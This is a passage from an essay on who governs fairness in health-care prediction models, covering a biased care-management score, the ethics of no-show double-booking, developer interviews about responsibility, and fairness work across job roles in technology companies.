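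The playbook says a senior executive should be in charge, as "steward". A diverse committee of clinicians, data scientists, ethicists, patients and others supports the steward, and a permanent team responds to concerns, checks documentation, updates the list and starts audits. This is much more specific than the "shared accountability" that Altamirano and colleagues recommend. But the playbook leaves open who approves the ideal target if the committee disagrees and who makes the final decision to suspend a model. An executive would usually have the power to do both, but might also be responsible for the savings the model is supposed to produce, which would make it hard to meet Thompson's requirement that overseers be independent.

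The evidence for the playbook comes mainly from its authors' work with dozens of organisations. They report that some models improved after retraining, but they do not compare organisations that appointed a steward with those that did not. One of them, Emily Bembeneck, told UChicago News that better regulation was among the best ways to address the problem. Two years later, *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda, still called for protocols to check whether a target variable is valid.

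On 25 October 2019, the day the study was published, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. Optum had confirmed the researchers' results and was working with them on a correction, but it called their conclusion "misleading", according to a Nature report in the AI Incident Database. In December, two senators asked large insurers whether they used diverse teams and routine audits, as described in Fierce Healthcare's *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*.

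The researchers hoped to use the new target in a later version of the score. In February 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate that many of the biased algorithms they had studied "remain in use today". He did not say whether Impact Pro was one of them, so his testimony does not show whether Optum ever changed the product. Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the hearing, blamed a lack of oversight, saying "Nobody is home. Nobody is watching," according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026).

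Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes use their buying power to require developers to state exactly what a model predicts, and to have its accuracy tested on independent data, overall and for each protected group. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company that offers such tests free of charge. A buyer could run the tests without seeing the model's code, but would still have to decide whether the stated target was the right one.

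## Double-booking patients predicted to miss appointments

The developer of the care-management score chose a poor stand-in for illness. A no-show model, which estimates how likely a patient is to miss an appointment, predicts something easier to measure, because clinics record who came. But even when its predictions are accurate and everyone on the team can see whom they affect, the team may disagree about whether it is fair to double-book patients based on them.

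*Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) explains that a patient who misses an appointment goes without care, and that another patient may have been unable to get an appointment that day because the clinic looked full. Many clinics therefore double-book, giving two patients the same slot in the expectation that one will not come. A model that predicts missed appointments lets them choose which patients to double-book. Researchers are still refining the method, and *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

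### From a prediction to a wait

Suppose two patients share a slot and each has a 40% chance of missing the visit. If their attendance is independent, both arrive 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and one of them has to wait. Neither arrives 16% of the time, so the clinician has someone to see in 84% of such slots, compared with 60% if the clinic had booked only one patient. Two patients who each have a 10% chance of missing their visit would both arrive 81% of the time. A clinic that wants full slots and short queues will therefore double-book the patients with the highest predicted risk of missing their visit.

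Patients' attendance is not always independent, since a snowstorm can keep both patients at home. If each patient still has a 40% risk of missing the appointment but they tend to be absent together, the clinic gets more empty slots and also more slots in which both arrive.

Both patients come in 36% of double-booked slots, but a patient who comes finds the other one there 60% of the time. All the waiting falls on people who kept their appointments.

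A scheduling program uses the predictions to search for the order of patients that minimises aW + bI + cO, where W is the patients' total expected waiting time, I the clinician's idle time and O the clinician's overtime. Someone has to choose the weights a, b and c, which determine how much patient waiting the clinic will accept to save a minute of a clinician's time.

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* gives an example with five patients and four half-hour slots. Patients C, D and E are the least likely to come. A has the first slot, D and E share the second, C has the third, and B has the last. The table adds illustrative numbers, assuming that C, D and E each have a 60% chance of coming, that every visit takes exactly 30 minutes, and that D and E are equally likely to go first.

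| Patient | Slot | Chance of a 30-minute wait for a patient who comes |
|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0% |
| D and E | Second, shared | 30% each |
| C | Third | 36% |
| B | Fourth | 22% |

C has a slot alone but is the most likely to wait, because a delay in the shared slot carries over into it. In the paper's example, C, D and E are Black and A and B are not. Predictions that differ by race on average are enough for the scheduling step to produce this result, even if it has no information about race.

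Such differences are common. *Personal, health system, and geosocial disparities in appointment nonadherence* examined family medicine clinics in Pennsylvania. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of missing an appointment were 1.24 to 1.65 times as high for ethnic minority groups as for White patients. They were 1.64 times as high for patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, as for those with commercial insurance.

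### Waiting times in one clinic's data

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. According to Jercich, in *Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*, they used about 40,000 appointments from the clinic, which is on the American East Coast. State-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients in the data wait about 30% longer than other patients.

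Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023) reported that the clinic was already using such an algorithm. Samorani and colleagues make a narrower claim about the patients "in our data set". The 30% figure is therefore best read as the result of applying the scheduling method to the clinic's records, not as a measured difference in actual waiting times.

The researchers then changed what the scheduling program minimises, leaving the no-show predictions unchanged. Under their "race-aware" objective, the program minimises the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, rather than that of all patients. Once that group's expected wait falls below the other's, the program reduces the other group's wait instead, which pushes the two closer together. A "race-unaware" alternative minimises the waits of the individual patients expected to wait longest, whatever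 their race.

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, which Samorani co-wrote, compares these objectives with two changes to the predictions. The losses in the table are relative to the state-of-the-art schedule.

| Method | Extra waiting time for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art schedule | About 30% | None |
| Same predicted risk for every patient | None | 14% |
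| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | Not statistically significant | 1% |

Leaving out data such as postcode and employment did not remove the disparity, because a patient's record of past no-shows also correlates with race. The race-aware objective reduced the disparity much more, with a 1% loss of efficiency. Samorani slightly overstated this result in telling Healthcare Brew that it achieved fairness "with no decrease in efficiency".

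Harris, the study's second author, called the method "a rare win-win-win situation" in a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021). She was responding to the worry that it would penalise patients who reliably show up. But unless total waiting falls, shorter waits for Black patients mean longer waits for others. This may well be fair, but the patients who wait longer could reasonably ask who decided that they should.

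The researchers had already made that decision themselves. According to the passages Jercich quotes, they started from the view that penalising Black patients for lower predicted attendance is unethical, because past discrimination and poverty help explain it. Their team included a business ethicist and the head of the Black Women's Health Imperative, but it did not have to run a clinic together. Some practitioners may also resist any schedule that uses race, though *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* argues that ignoring race leaves existing racism in place. However, Banja and colleagues point out that American courts have found that some direct advantages for disadvantaged groups, such as hiring quotas, may discriminate against others.

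### A dispute between staff, developer and executives

Banja and colleagues imagine a hospital whose informatics group has been working with a commercial developer on a model that double-books patients who are likely to miss their appointments. When the group presents the plan to clinical leaders, some of the clinic's staff object.

The staff argue that whenever the model is wrong, clinicians will be overworked and patients will have longer waits and shorter visits. Poorer patients will suffer most, because they miss more appointments, often for reasons beyond their control. Some of those reasons may lie with the clinic. *Nudging New York*, which analysed 53,149 visits to 11 community health facilities, found that the strongest predictor of a no-show was whether the patient was assigned to a provider with a regular list of patients. The second strongest was the time between booking and appointment,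 and a clinic has more control over both factors than a patient does.

The executives reply that the hospital's finances are precarious and that its survival matters more than a longer wait for some patients. This is a strong argument if the danger is real, since poorer patients may have the fewest alternatives if the hospital closes. Double-booking can also help patients directly by giving someone an appointment that would otherwise go unused. But the executives' argument depends on how much money the model would recover and whether another measure would recover as much, and perhaps only they have those figures.

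The developer and the executives also argue that a group statistically likely to miss appointments should bear the resulting burdens. Their strongest argument is that someone has to wait in any overbooked schedule, and patients who almost always come have done the least to make overbooking necessary. The staff's strongest reply is that a patient who comes has done nothing to make it necessary that day either. A more accurate model would not resolve this disagreement, which is about whether a clinic may hold a group's record against a member who turned up.

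The race-aware schedule could reduce the difference between Black and other patients with little downside for the executives, but it would not necessarily relieve the staff or shorten waits for poor patients within each racial group. Harris told her university, VCU, that a clinic can apply the same approach to other demographic or socio-economic groups. The clinic would then need data on those groups, and someone would have to choose which groups to consider.

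Banja and colleagues suggest changes that the two sides could negotiate. The model could double-book only patients who need a short visit or do not need a physician, or only at quiet times. The clinic could also leave a few minutes between appointments. These compromises have drawbacks too. With five minutes between half-hour visits, for example, an eight-hour day has room for 13 visits instead of 16, which could cancel much of the gain from double-booking.

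### Who would run the negotiation

Banja and colleagues use this case to argue that the definition of fairness should be negotiated separately for each model. A clinic could minimise total waiting, equalise waiting between groups or, as in *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024), guarantee each person a maximum wait. All three aims are reasonable, and they can produce different schedules.

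Their other cases show that disagreement is not always between professions. In one, data scientists building a model to ration hospital care during a new COVID outbreak disagree over whether to favour impoverished patients, favour essential workers or treat everyone alike. In another, clinicians disagree about a model whose predictions of death prompt some staff to press families to end intensive care. Banja and colleagues suggest using those predictions to start compassionate conversations and refer patients to palliative care instead. In the last case, the owners of a mental health facility disagree with clinicians who fear that a documentation tool will leak patients' data.

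They also want teams to keep revisiting the agreement while the model is in use. This may matter more for a no-show model than for most others, because if long waits discourage double-booked patients from returning, their no-show risk rises and they will be double-booked more often.

All four cases are invented, so the essay is an argument about how such collaborations should work, not evidence that real teams reach agreement this way. Its proposals also leave important parts of the negotiation unresolved.

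Banja and colleagues recommend assessing a model's impact from the earliest stage of the relationship between developer and clinicians, but they do not say whose job it is to start. In their scheduling case, the informatics group is already working with the developer by the time the staff object, so the argument is about a plan that other people have made.

Someone must also decide when the parties cannot agree. The essay proposes "a governance structure that adjudicates and manages the risks", but does not specify who would sit on it or whether it could stop a model. The executives could order the clinic to go ahead, but they are a party to the dispute, so the staff would have little reason to accept their ruling as fair. Thompson's call for independent overseers was meant to avoid this conflict of interest. Federal rules offer limited help, because the 2024 US provision on discrimination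 through patient care decision tools does not cover scheduling, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*.

The patients who would have to wait take no part in the decision. Banja and colleagues endorse advisory councils drawn from a broad range of users and want impact assessments to include the public's views, though they admit that the public would first need considerable education. An advisory council may have no power to reject a plan. It may also miss the people most affected, since someone who cannot get time off for a medical appointment may be unable to get it for a council meeting.

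Patients' views could well change the discussion. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* (2024) reports a late 2021 survey of 1,488 American adults, in which 36.6% were comfortable with models that predict missed appointments, compared with 55.8% for models that diagnose stroke in an emergency. People who had experienced discrimination in health care had about half the odds of being comfortable with administrative models, which predict missed appointments and bill payment.

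### Two clinics that reached a decision

At East Carolina University's student clinic, several key clinical staff doubted the value of overbooking. An interdisciplinary team addressed their concern about burnout by building a model that included its cost when appointments exceeded the clinic's capacity. *Overbooking Increases Patient Access at East Carolina University's Student Health Services Clinic* reports that this model was instrumental in persuading them, and the clinic attributed savings of $95,000 per semester to the new process. It is harder to include the concerns of patients who have no representative on the team.

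Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, decided against using predicted no-shows to double-book, Becker's Hospital Review reports in *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases*. They reviewed a no-show model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, before using it. Its inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The team rebuilt the model without personal characteristics but realised that past no-shows could still reflect a patient's inability to leave work. It therefore allowed only "patient-positive" responses to a high score.

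No-show rates in the 12 clinics that used the revised model fell by an average of 9% from the year before. There was no comparison group, so other changes could explain some of the fall. In the New York facilities, a reminder, which is a gentler measure than double-booking, had minimal effect on no-shows overall. A hospital that gives up double-booking may therefore still have to decide how many empty slots to accept.

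## Interviews with people who build health-care AI

For *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) asked 40 developers of health-care AI about the potential harms of their work. Many recognised that prediction tools could harm patients, but they disagreed about whose job it was to prevent that. These interviews record what real developers said, whereas the developer in Banja and colleagues' scheduling dispute is imaginary, and the study of the care-management score does not record what the score's makers were thinking.

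### Forty developers at 15 organisations

The researchers started from a list of 96 American organisations that make predictive tools for health care and picked 15 of different types and sizes. They found staff through LinkedIn and referrals, contacted 76 people between July 2019 and July 2020, and interviewed the 40 who agreed. Of these, 32 worked for software and IT companies, five for hospitals and three for health insurers, so the results mostly describe commercial developers. Sixteen were senior managers, and 14 had an advanced degree in a health field. People who felt uneasy about the subject may have declined to take part.

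*Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar and colleagues, 2023, Journal of Medical Internet Research) uses the same 40 interviews as *Not in my AI*. It describes the harms that developers recognised, while *Not in my AI* concentrates on how they talked about responsibility. The Greenwall Foundation, which helped to fund the work, also lists a 2024 paper from the project. Because the same people gave the answers, agreement between these papers is not independent confirmation.

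The developers named harms to individuals, groups and the health system. A tool could direct care away from patients who need it or expose private information. It could treat some groups worse than others, and one developer cited the then-new study of the care-management score. It could also erode doctors' skills, overwhelm staff with alerts or spend money that would do more good elsewhere.

The interviewees blamed many of these harms on conditions they saw as fixed, such as models that nobody can explain, records in incompatible formats and an industry that tolerates failure. One developer said that a team can fit a model to "a big pile of garbage" without realising it. Bad data is a real problem, but a team that blames bias on the data has less reason to examine its own choices. Nichol, Sankar and colleagues warn that self-regulation will be difficult if developers consider the causes of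 harm inescapable.

### Developers who accepted responsibility

Some developers said their design decisions had moral consequences. One thought the developers would share the blame if a tool wrongly flagged a patient who then went through a stressful treatment. Others said that mistakes matter more in health care than in other industries, or that they did the job to help patients.

Another developer said that the data scientist had to decide whether to tune a model for precision or recall, because colleagues outside data science did not understand the choice. Precision is the share of a model's alerts that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Improving one usually worsens the other. For a model that handled insurance claims, the developer would rather see claims paid than denied and would tune it accordingly.

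This is conscientious but a weak safeguard. The data scientist takes responsibility for the setting, yet nobody with the authority to decide has approved it. A colleague with different values could choose the opposite setting, and the people affected would probably never find out.

One developer described helping to steer an analytics team away from predicting cost, the target of the care-management score. But Nichol and colleagues found that few developers described doing anything to prevent harm, possibly because they did not know how or felt they had no power to.

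### Moral disengagement

Other developers distanced themselves from the harms. Nichol and colleagues compare their statements to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off the self-criticism that normally keeps them to their own standards. According to *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury*, the theory explains how ordinary people can gradually start taking part in practices they would otherwise reject.

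The researchers identified eight forms. The first four in the table play down the risk, and the last four play down the developer's role.

| Form | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| No difference | Identity theft can ruin a life more thoroughly than a leaked diagnosis |
| Status quo is worse | A doctor who decides on gut feeling is scarier than a computer |
| Risks justified by benefits | Machine learning has penalised minorities, but it has a lot to offer medicine |
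| Not in my AI | Bias is more of a problem for other technologies, such as devices |
| ML doesn't make decisions | The tool only points, and the clinician decides whether to treat |
| Off-label use | The effects depend on the motives of the people who use the tool |
| Not my job | The developer is not a health economist and has not tried to optimise for such effects |
| Regulation prevents harms | The company discussed a possible misuse and relied on federal law to stop it |

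Some of these arguments are weaker than they sound. Clinicians' control over the final decision did little to correct the care-management score. Developers who relied on regulation often knew little about it. Nichol, Sankar and colleagues add that only a small share of these tools count as medical devices under the Food and Drug Administration's rules. Some developers were relying on regulators to prevent harm, but the agency was proposing to give developers more of that responsibility.

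Other statements may be accurate. A data scientist who has no training in health economics, and whose employer never asked for any, is correct to say that it is not part of the job. "Disengagement" fits better when someone has a duty and explains it away. Nichol and colleagues do not claim that Bandura's psychological mechanism was at work in the people they interviewed.

They report that almost no developers made both engaged and disengaged statements. But they quote Participant 26 as an example of both, engaged for wanting the company's products to benefit patients and disengaged for relying on federal law. The eight forms are therefore safer for classifying statements than for classifying people.

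The interviews also don't show what the developers did at work. They may have tested for bias after dismissing it in the interview, or spoken of duty without ever testing for it. Nichol and colleagues say that they did not ask about responsibility directly, although the companion paper lists developers' role in mitigation among the topics. If the question did not come up, we can infer little from a developer's not mentioning responsibility. In *Machine learning for precision medicine*, den Braven, Nichol and colleagues (2026) also warn that people tend to give researchers answers that make them look good. The dismissive statements may therefore be more revealing than the conscientious ones.

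### Researchers and physicians on choosing the question

Academic researchers and physicians worried about an earlier stage, when a project's question and team are chosen. *Physicians’ and Machine Learning Researchers’ Perspectives on Ethical Issues* (JMIR AI, 2023) draws on interviews with 10 machine learning researchers and 11 physicians at six American academic institutions. The interview questions were broad, but 18 of the 21 interviewees brought up at least one of these choices.

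The interviewees said teams often pick a problem because it is technically interesting or fashionable, and that universities reward publications more than tools that work in a clinic. Several wanted clinicians, patients and communities to take part from the start. One researcher complained that ideas tend to come from "a very homogenous team of people" rather than from a community's real questions. The care-management score supports their concern, since its main fault was the choice of target. But the paper covers only this first stage and leaves development and clinical use to a later report, so it does not show that the interviewees cared less about testing or monitoring.

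The interviewees' proposals focused more on who should join a team than on who should have the final say. They noted that medicine has oaths and review boards, while machine learning mostly relies on voluntary guidelines. "Right now the system relies on people like me doing the right thing," one researcher said. A physician expected doctors to "own AI" as they had owned earlier technologies, but thought they would first have to learn how the algorithms work.

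### Accountability in an English hospital trust

Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 staff at one National Health Service trust in the West Midlands. Their table of participants lists 28 clinicians, six developers and six administrators, though another passage gives different numbers.

Of the 40 interviewees, 28 thought that clinicians should bear the primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 thought that developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 held both views. The views are compatible if the clinician is accountable to the patient and others are accountable for the tool. The paper does not break the figures down by profession, so the 28 people who named clinicians were not necessarily the 28 clinicians.

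One interviewee, a doctor who signs the treatment orders, asked how much of the blame would fall on the developers if the tool's advice was wrong. An administrator described logging every recommendation and whether staff followed it, and investigating when errors recurred. A developer asked whether wrongly prioritising a patient would count as the user's error or the algorithm's, and wanted an agreed protocol for such cases.

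Some staff had already dealt with bias. A biomedical scientist said a tool had missed certain cell abnormalities in minority populations, so the laboratory had to double-check everything. A developer had retrained a model that favoured elderly patients, but warned that the bias could return. In all, 16 participants mentioned misleading recommendations for minority groups. The paper gives this as 66.7%, which would be correct for 24 participants but not for 40.

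### The task left between professions

For each group, the table compares what members said they would do and what they expected of others. Members of the same group disagreed with each other, especially the American developers.

| Group | Took on | Expected of others |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | Some accepted responsibility for design choices | Clinicians would check predictions, and regulators would prevent misuse |
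| American academic researchers | Some tried to follow ethical standards voluntarily | Universities would change incentives and training |
| American physicians | Some wanted to learn how the tools work | Developers would start from a clinical need |
| English clinicians | The final decision about each patient | Developers would share the blame for bad advice |
| English administrators | Logging recommendations and investigating errors | Clinicians would review the output |
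| English developers | Feedback features and retraining | Clinicians would question the output |

No group clearly took responsibility for comparing the tool's results across patient groups once it is in use, or for deciding how large a difference is acceptable. Clinicians see one patient at a time, and developers may never see the results. Someone could find a difference in the administrator's log, but only by sorting it by patient group.

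This gap is an inference from separate studies, none of which measured it. Twelve participants in the English trust mentioned regular bias tests and audits, so someone there may have been checking for bias, but Nouis and colleagues do not report who ran the tests or who could withdraw a tool that failed. Much of the discussion was about who would be accountable if a patient was harmed, which does not settle who should look for disparities beforehand. Sharing the blame more widely may only bring back the problem of many hands, which *No One to Blame* (2026) also describes.

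### Individual attitudes or the division of labour

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, offer a structural explanation for similar statements. They interviewed 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents, mostly outside health care. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI can do harm, but they usually thought that dealing with it was the job of someone outside their own team.

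Widder and Nafus attribute this to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts. Each part shows other engineers only what they need to use it, so hundreds of people can build a large system that none of them fully understands. But foreseeing a harm often requires knowing both where the data came from and how people will use the result. Widder (2023) writes in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that modularity "fractures the knowledge" needed to foresee such harms.

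One engineer built a translation demo from existing components. He left faults in the underlying framework to its makers and expected the client who deployed the service to bear the final responsibility. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machine collected its images, so he could not judge the limits of his data, however conscientious he was. Widder and Nafus doubt that better documentation would have helped him, because he was poorly placed to interpret it.

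Employers also divide up the ethical work. One participant had no time set aside for it and no instructions from superiors to do it. At another company, engineers filled in the ethics assessments, although a user researcher who talked to customers thought he might have had more to contribute. Some teams gave the paperwork to contractors.

Attitudes still matter, because people in similar jobs behaved differently. One team in the study, uneasy about a request to track garment workers, kept delaying the project until the client gave up. Modularity also does little to explain an argument such as "the status quo is worse", which is about the size of the risk rather than whose job it is to address it.

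The two explanations also overlap. Bandura's theory includes passing responsibility to a superior or spreading it across a group, and *The Impact of Exploitative Leadership and Moral Disengagement on Nurses’ Work Withdrawal* argues that hierarchical teams make both easier. The way an organisation divides its work can give people an excuse for not taking responsibility, and individuals differ in whether they use it.

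The division of labour seems the better explanation for why fairness work is not done, because even developers who accepted responsibility for it rarely described acting on it. Company incentives probably contribute too. But neither research team compared organisations that divide the work differently, so the interviews cannot establish the cause.

### What each explanation implies

If attitudes are the main problem, training is the obvious remedy. Codes of ethics alone look unpromising. Nichol, Sankar and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking people to consider a professional code had "no observed effect" on their design decisions.

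den Braven and colleagues, who include three of the original interview team, tried a more active approach. They put 20 developers into five groups and gave them three hypothetical tasks about people at risk of diabetes. The groups planned a research project, then a tool for a health system, and then the same tool again, this time imagining that they were patients of that health system. The developers wrote down their considerations on virtual sticky notes. Social and ethical issues appeared on 5 of 153 notes (3%) in the first task, 10 of 138 (7%) in the second and 23 of 79 (29%) in the third.

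The increase is large, but every group did the tasks in the same order. By the third task they had already written down most of their technical ideas, which would raise the share of other notes even if the exercise had no effect. The number of ethical notes also more than doubled, so the task order is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers did not check whether the developers tested their models differently once back at work. Developers who imagine themselves as patients may also overlook people whose lives are unlike theirs. One participant noticed this risk and promised to pay extra attention to populations "not similar to me".

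If the division of labour is the main problem, organisations have to change who does what. Widder and Nafus suggest a manager could keep the work divided but assign each ethical task to a specific role. Each team could add what it knows to documentation that is passed along with the model. This is the easiest change to adopt, though it leaves out the people the model affects. Customers could also question suppliers about their data and write the answers into contracts, as buyers of physical goods often do.

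*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knows, controls and can prevent, while keeping the regulated user primarily responsible. Under this proposal, a hospital using a prediction model would probably be responsible for comparing outcomes between groups, because it has the records, and the developer would be responsible for correcting the model, because it controls the code.

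The most radical option Widder and Nafus describe is to give up modular development and build each system with the people who will use it. In one project they cite, a team worked with community health workers in North Carolina who were trying to make access to vaccines fairer for Black and Latino residents. The team met with them weekly for 19 months, and regularly for another six, to create a single patient intake form. Few hospitals could work this way for every model they use.

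## Fairness work across job roles in technology companies

Widder and Nafus suggested that a manager could keep work divided but assign each ethical task to a specific role. In many technology companies nobody has assigned these tasks, so employees who care about fairness have had to improvise. Their teams are a useful comparison for health care because they also mix professions. Data scientists and machine learning engineers build the model, product managers decide what the product should do and when to release it, and user experience (UX) researchers and designers study its users.

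Early research on these teams looked at the tools they lacked. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed another 267 practitioners. Most interviewees said their teams saw data collection as the most important place to intervene, but academics were mostly writing methods to correct a model after someone else had collected the data. Many methods also required each individual's race or sex, which teams often did not have.

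In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied how people in different roles get one another to cooperate. They interviewed 17 practitioners and then held five workshops with 12, six of whom they had interviewed. The 23 participants came from 17 companies, and most worked at large ones. They included six data scientists, six UX practitioners and three product managers. All had worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles.

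### Bridging the gap between professions

Deng and colleagues use "bridging" to mean helping people in one role understand what fairness means to people in another. Engineers on the participants' teams tended to look only at a model's output. Product managers and UX researchers knew what worried customers but not how to turn those worries into a test.

One product manager turned some of the team's regular progress meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where the whole team reviewed how the model could fail and its false positive and false negative rates for each use. At every step in building the model, the product side had to state a fairness requirement and the engineers had to have a guideline for implementing it. In the hypothetical hospital, the clinician who objects to wasted visits and the data scientist who defends equal error rates would have reviewed the same figures at such a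 meeting before launch, which would have clarified their disagreement even if it didn't resolve it.

Other participants wrote explanatory materials. A data scientist and several UX researchers compiled a glossary that explained terms such as equalized odds through situations from their company's health-care services. A machine learning engineer at a small consulting company kept getting the same questions from colleagues, so they wrote a crash course on fairness in their spare time. The company later gave the course to all new employees, so it could keep helping people even if the engineer left.

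Participants said that after such sessions their colleagues understood each other's goals and used more similar terms. Deng and colleagues did not observe the teams or test their models, so it is unknown whether the products became fairer. Bridging also fails if colleagues in other roles lose interest. One research scientist described engineers and data scientists walking out of meetings, leaving the scientist to do most of the remaining work.

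### Piggybacking on privacy reviews and scores

Another data scientist had written checklists to help product teams spot racial bias, but the company rejected them several times. A teammate then suggested adding the questions to an existing mandatory form. The privacy team had a ten-question "privacy impact assessment" that every product team had to complete before launching a feature. The data scientist won the privacy team's support and added a set of questions about fairness. After that, people from other teams got in touch, wanting to work on fairness too.

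Deng and colleagues call this tactic "piggybacking". It worked because teams had to complete the privacy form before launch but could skip the separate checklist. However, making a question compulsory only ensures that teams answer it, and Deng and colleagues do not say whether anyone could stop a launch over a poor answer on fairness. A privacy specialist also may not know how to judge a subgroup evaluation.

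The two aims can also conflict. Privacy reviewers often want teams to collect less personal data, while subgroup evaluations need data on race, sex or income. The data scientist wanted the company to examine these trade-offs openly and doubted that the arrangement would last without more resources from senior leaders. A product manager who had also added "little things" to the company's privacy practice hoped to replace them with a separate fairness assessment when more colleagues supported the idea. All the participants who used privacy procedures for fairness work were at companies with at least 25,000 employees, and smaller companies may have no such procedures.

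Participants also took advantage of engineers' preference for numbers. The product manager who ran the co-evaluation meetings rated models from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any that came without a fairness analysis. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said. The scores gave engineers a reason to do the analysis, though not necessarily to act on what they found. Another product manager used a software toolkit to calculate disparities because data scientists found numbers easier to discuss, but worried about "losing a lot of nuances of fairness".

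This could happen at the hypothetical hospital. Suppose it scored its model by the gap in alert rates between the two groups, which was 11 percentage points, with 42 alerts per 100 patients in group A and 31 in group B. The team could close the gap by sending 11 more alerts per 100 patients in group B. But only half as many patients need a visit in group B as in group A, and most of group B's alerts are already wrong. The score would improve even if all the new alerts were wrong too.

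### Checklists need someone behind them

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Few earlier AI ethics checklists seemed to have involved the people who would use them. The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners, drafted a checklist, and revised it after each of two rounds of workshops.

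The checklist covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to changes after its launch. Many items prompt discussion, such as one that tells teams to seek concerns from affected groups, subject experts and colleagues. It sets no numerical thresholds, which some participants had feared would be easy to game. The published version, *AI Fairness Checklist*, also warns that considering race, gender and age separately can hide harm to people in overlapping groups.

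Participants in a study by Madaio and colleagues hoped a checklist would make it less risky to speak up. One said the development process had no set point for raising concerns, so the only way to raise one was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Another wanted a "big red button" that people could press without becoming known as troublemakers. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which surgical checklists made nurses feel more able to raise safety concerns. They also cite research on airline pilots who skipped checklist items they considered redundant and so missed critical actions.

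Participants therefore wanted senior leaders to back the checklist and each team to adapt it to its own work. They had seen such backing help make products accessible to people with disabilities. One participant said that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems but now "definitely block shipping". Without a comparable rule for fairness, a team could complete the checklist, find a serious disparity and still launch the product.

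Monitoring fairness after launch looked especially difficult. Participants' teams typically tracked measures such as speed, revenue and user numbers, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand. Madaio and colleagues planned to try the checklist with real teams later, so the 2020 study cannot show whether it changes any product. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* later examined how practitioners adapt the checklist to their own projects, and an Amsterdam health-record project has used a checklist for specific roles.

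### Volunteers and annual reviews

Deng and colleagues use "invisible labour" to mean effort that colleagues and managers neither notice nor reward. The engineer who wrote the crash course sometimes had to revise it several times in a week to keep up with new research, but managers usually overlooked such work. A woman of colour, she was frustrated that colleagues avoided responsibility but felt uncomfortable lecturing them about why fairness mattered. When a UX practitioner scheduled another workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer at the last one.

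Participants said most of their organisations left fairness out of annual reviews and other incentives. Suppose two engineers each work 40 hours a week and one spends four of those hours testing for disparities. If their manager only counts finished features, the engineer who tests has 10% less time for work that earns a good review. Most people will avoid that disadvantage, so the testing falls to the few who care enough to accept it. As long as they keep testing, the manager has little reason to fund the work. If they leave, the company may not look for a replacement, because the work was never in their job descriptions.

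In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) had already found much of this pattern in late 2019 by interviewing 26 people at 19 organisations about their work on responsible AI, a broader term that includes fairness. Eleven did this work outside their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. Volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. One interviewee who raised fairness at work kept encountering the question "Whose job is this?" Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, though the paper does not say why.

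In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to go into use, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. But some volunteers risked their careers by doing this work, and companies mostly acted under outside pressure, especially from the media. One tactic was to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

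Deng and colleagues recommend creating formal roles for fairness work and counting the time spent on it in performance indicators, though they acknowledge that fairness is hard to quantify. If a company rewards hours, employees may hold workshops that nobody needs, and if it rewards a small measured gap, they may choose whichever test gives the smallest one. A participant in Madaio and colleagues' study proposed instead showing a vice president each quarter how every product manager was doing on fairness, marked green, yellow or red. The vice president could then ask what was wrong and help set priorities. This would give a senior person both the information and the power to act, though another participant warned that product managers are often rewarded for looking as if they have done the right thing.

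Time pressure would remain. "I get paid to go fast," said one of Madaio and colleagues' participants, adding that competitors released something every week. At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted employees, oversight committees and board members to be able to veto a system, with no one able to overrule them. A veto would protect fairness from a deadline only if someone who holds it is required to review the system.

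### Who sets, checks and waives fairness requirements

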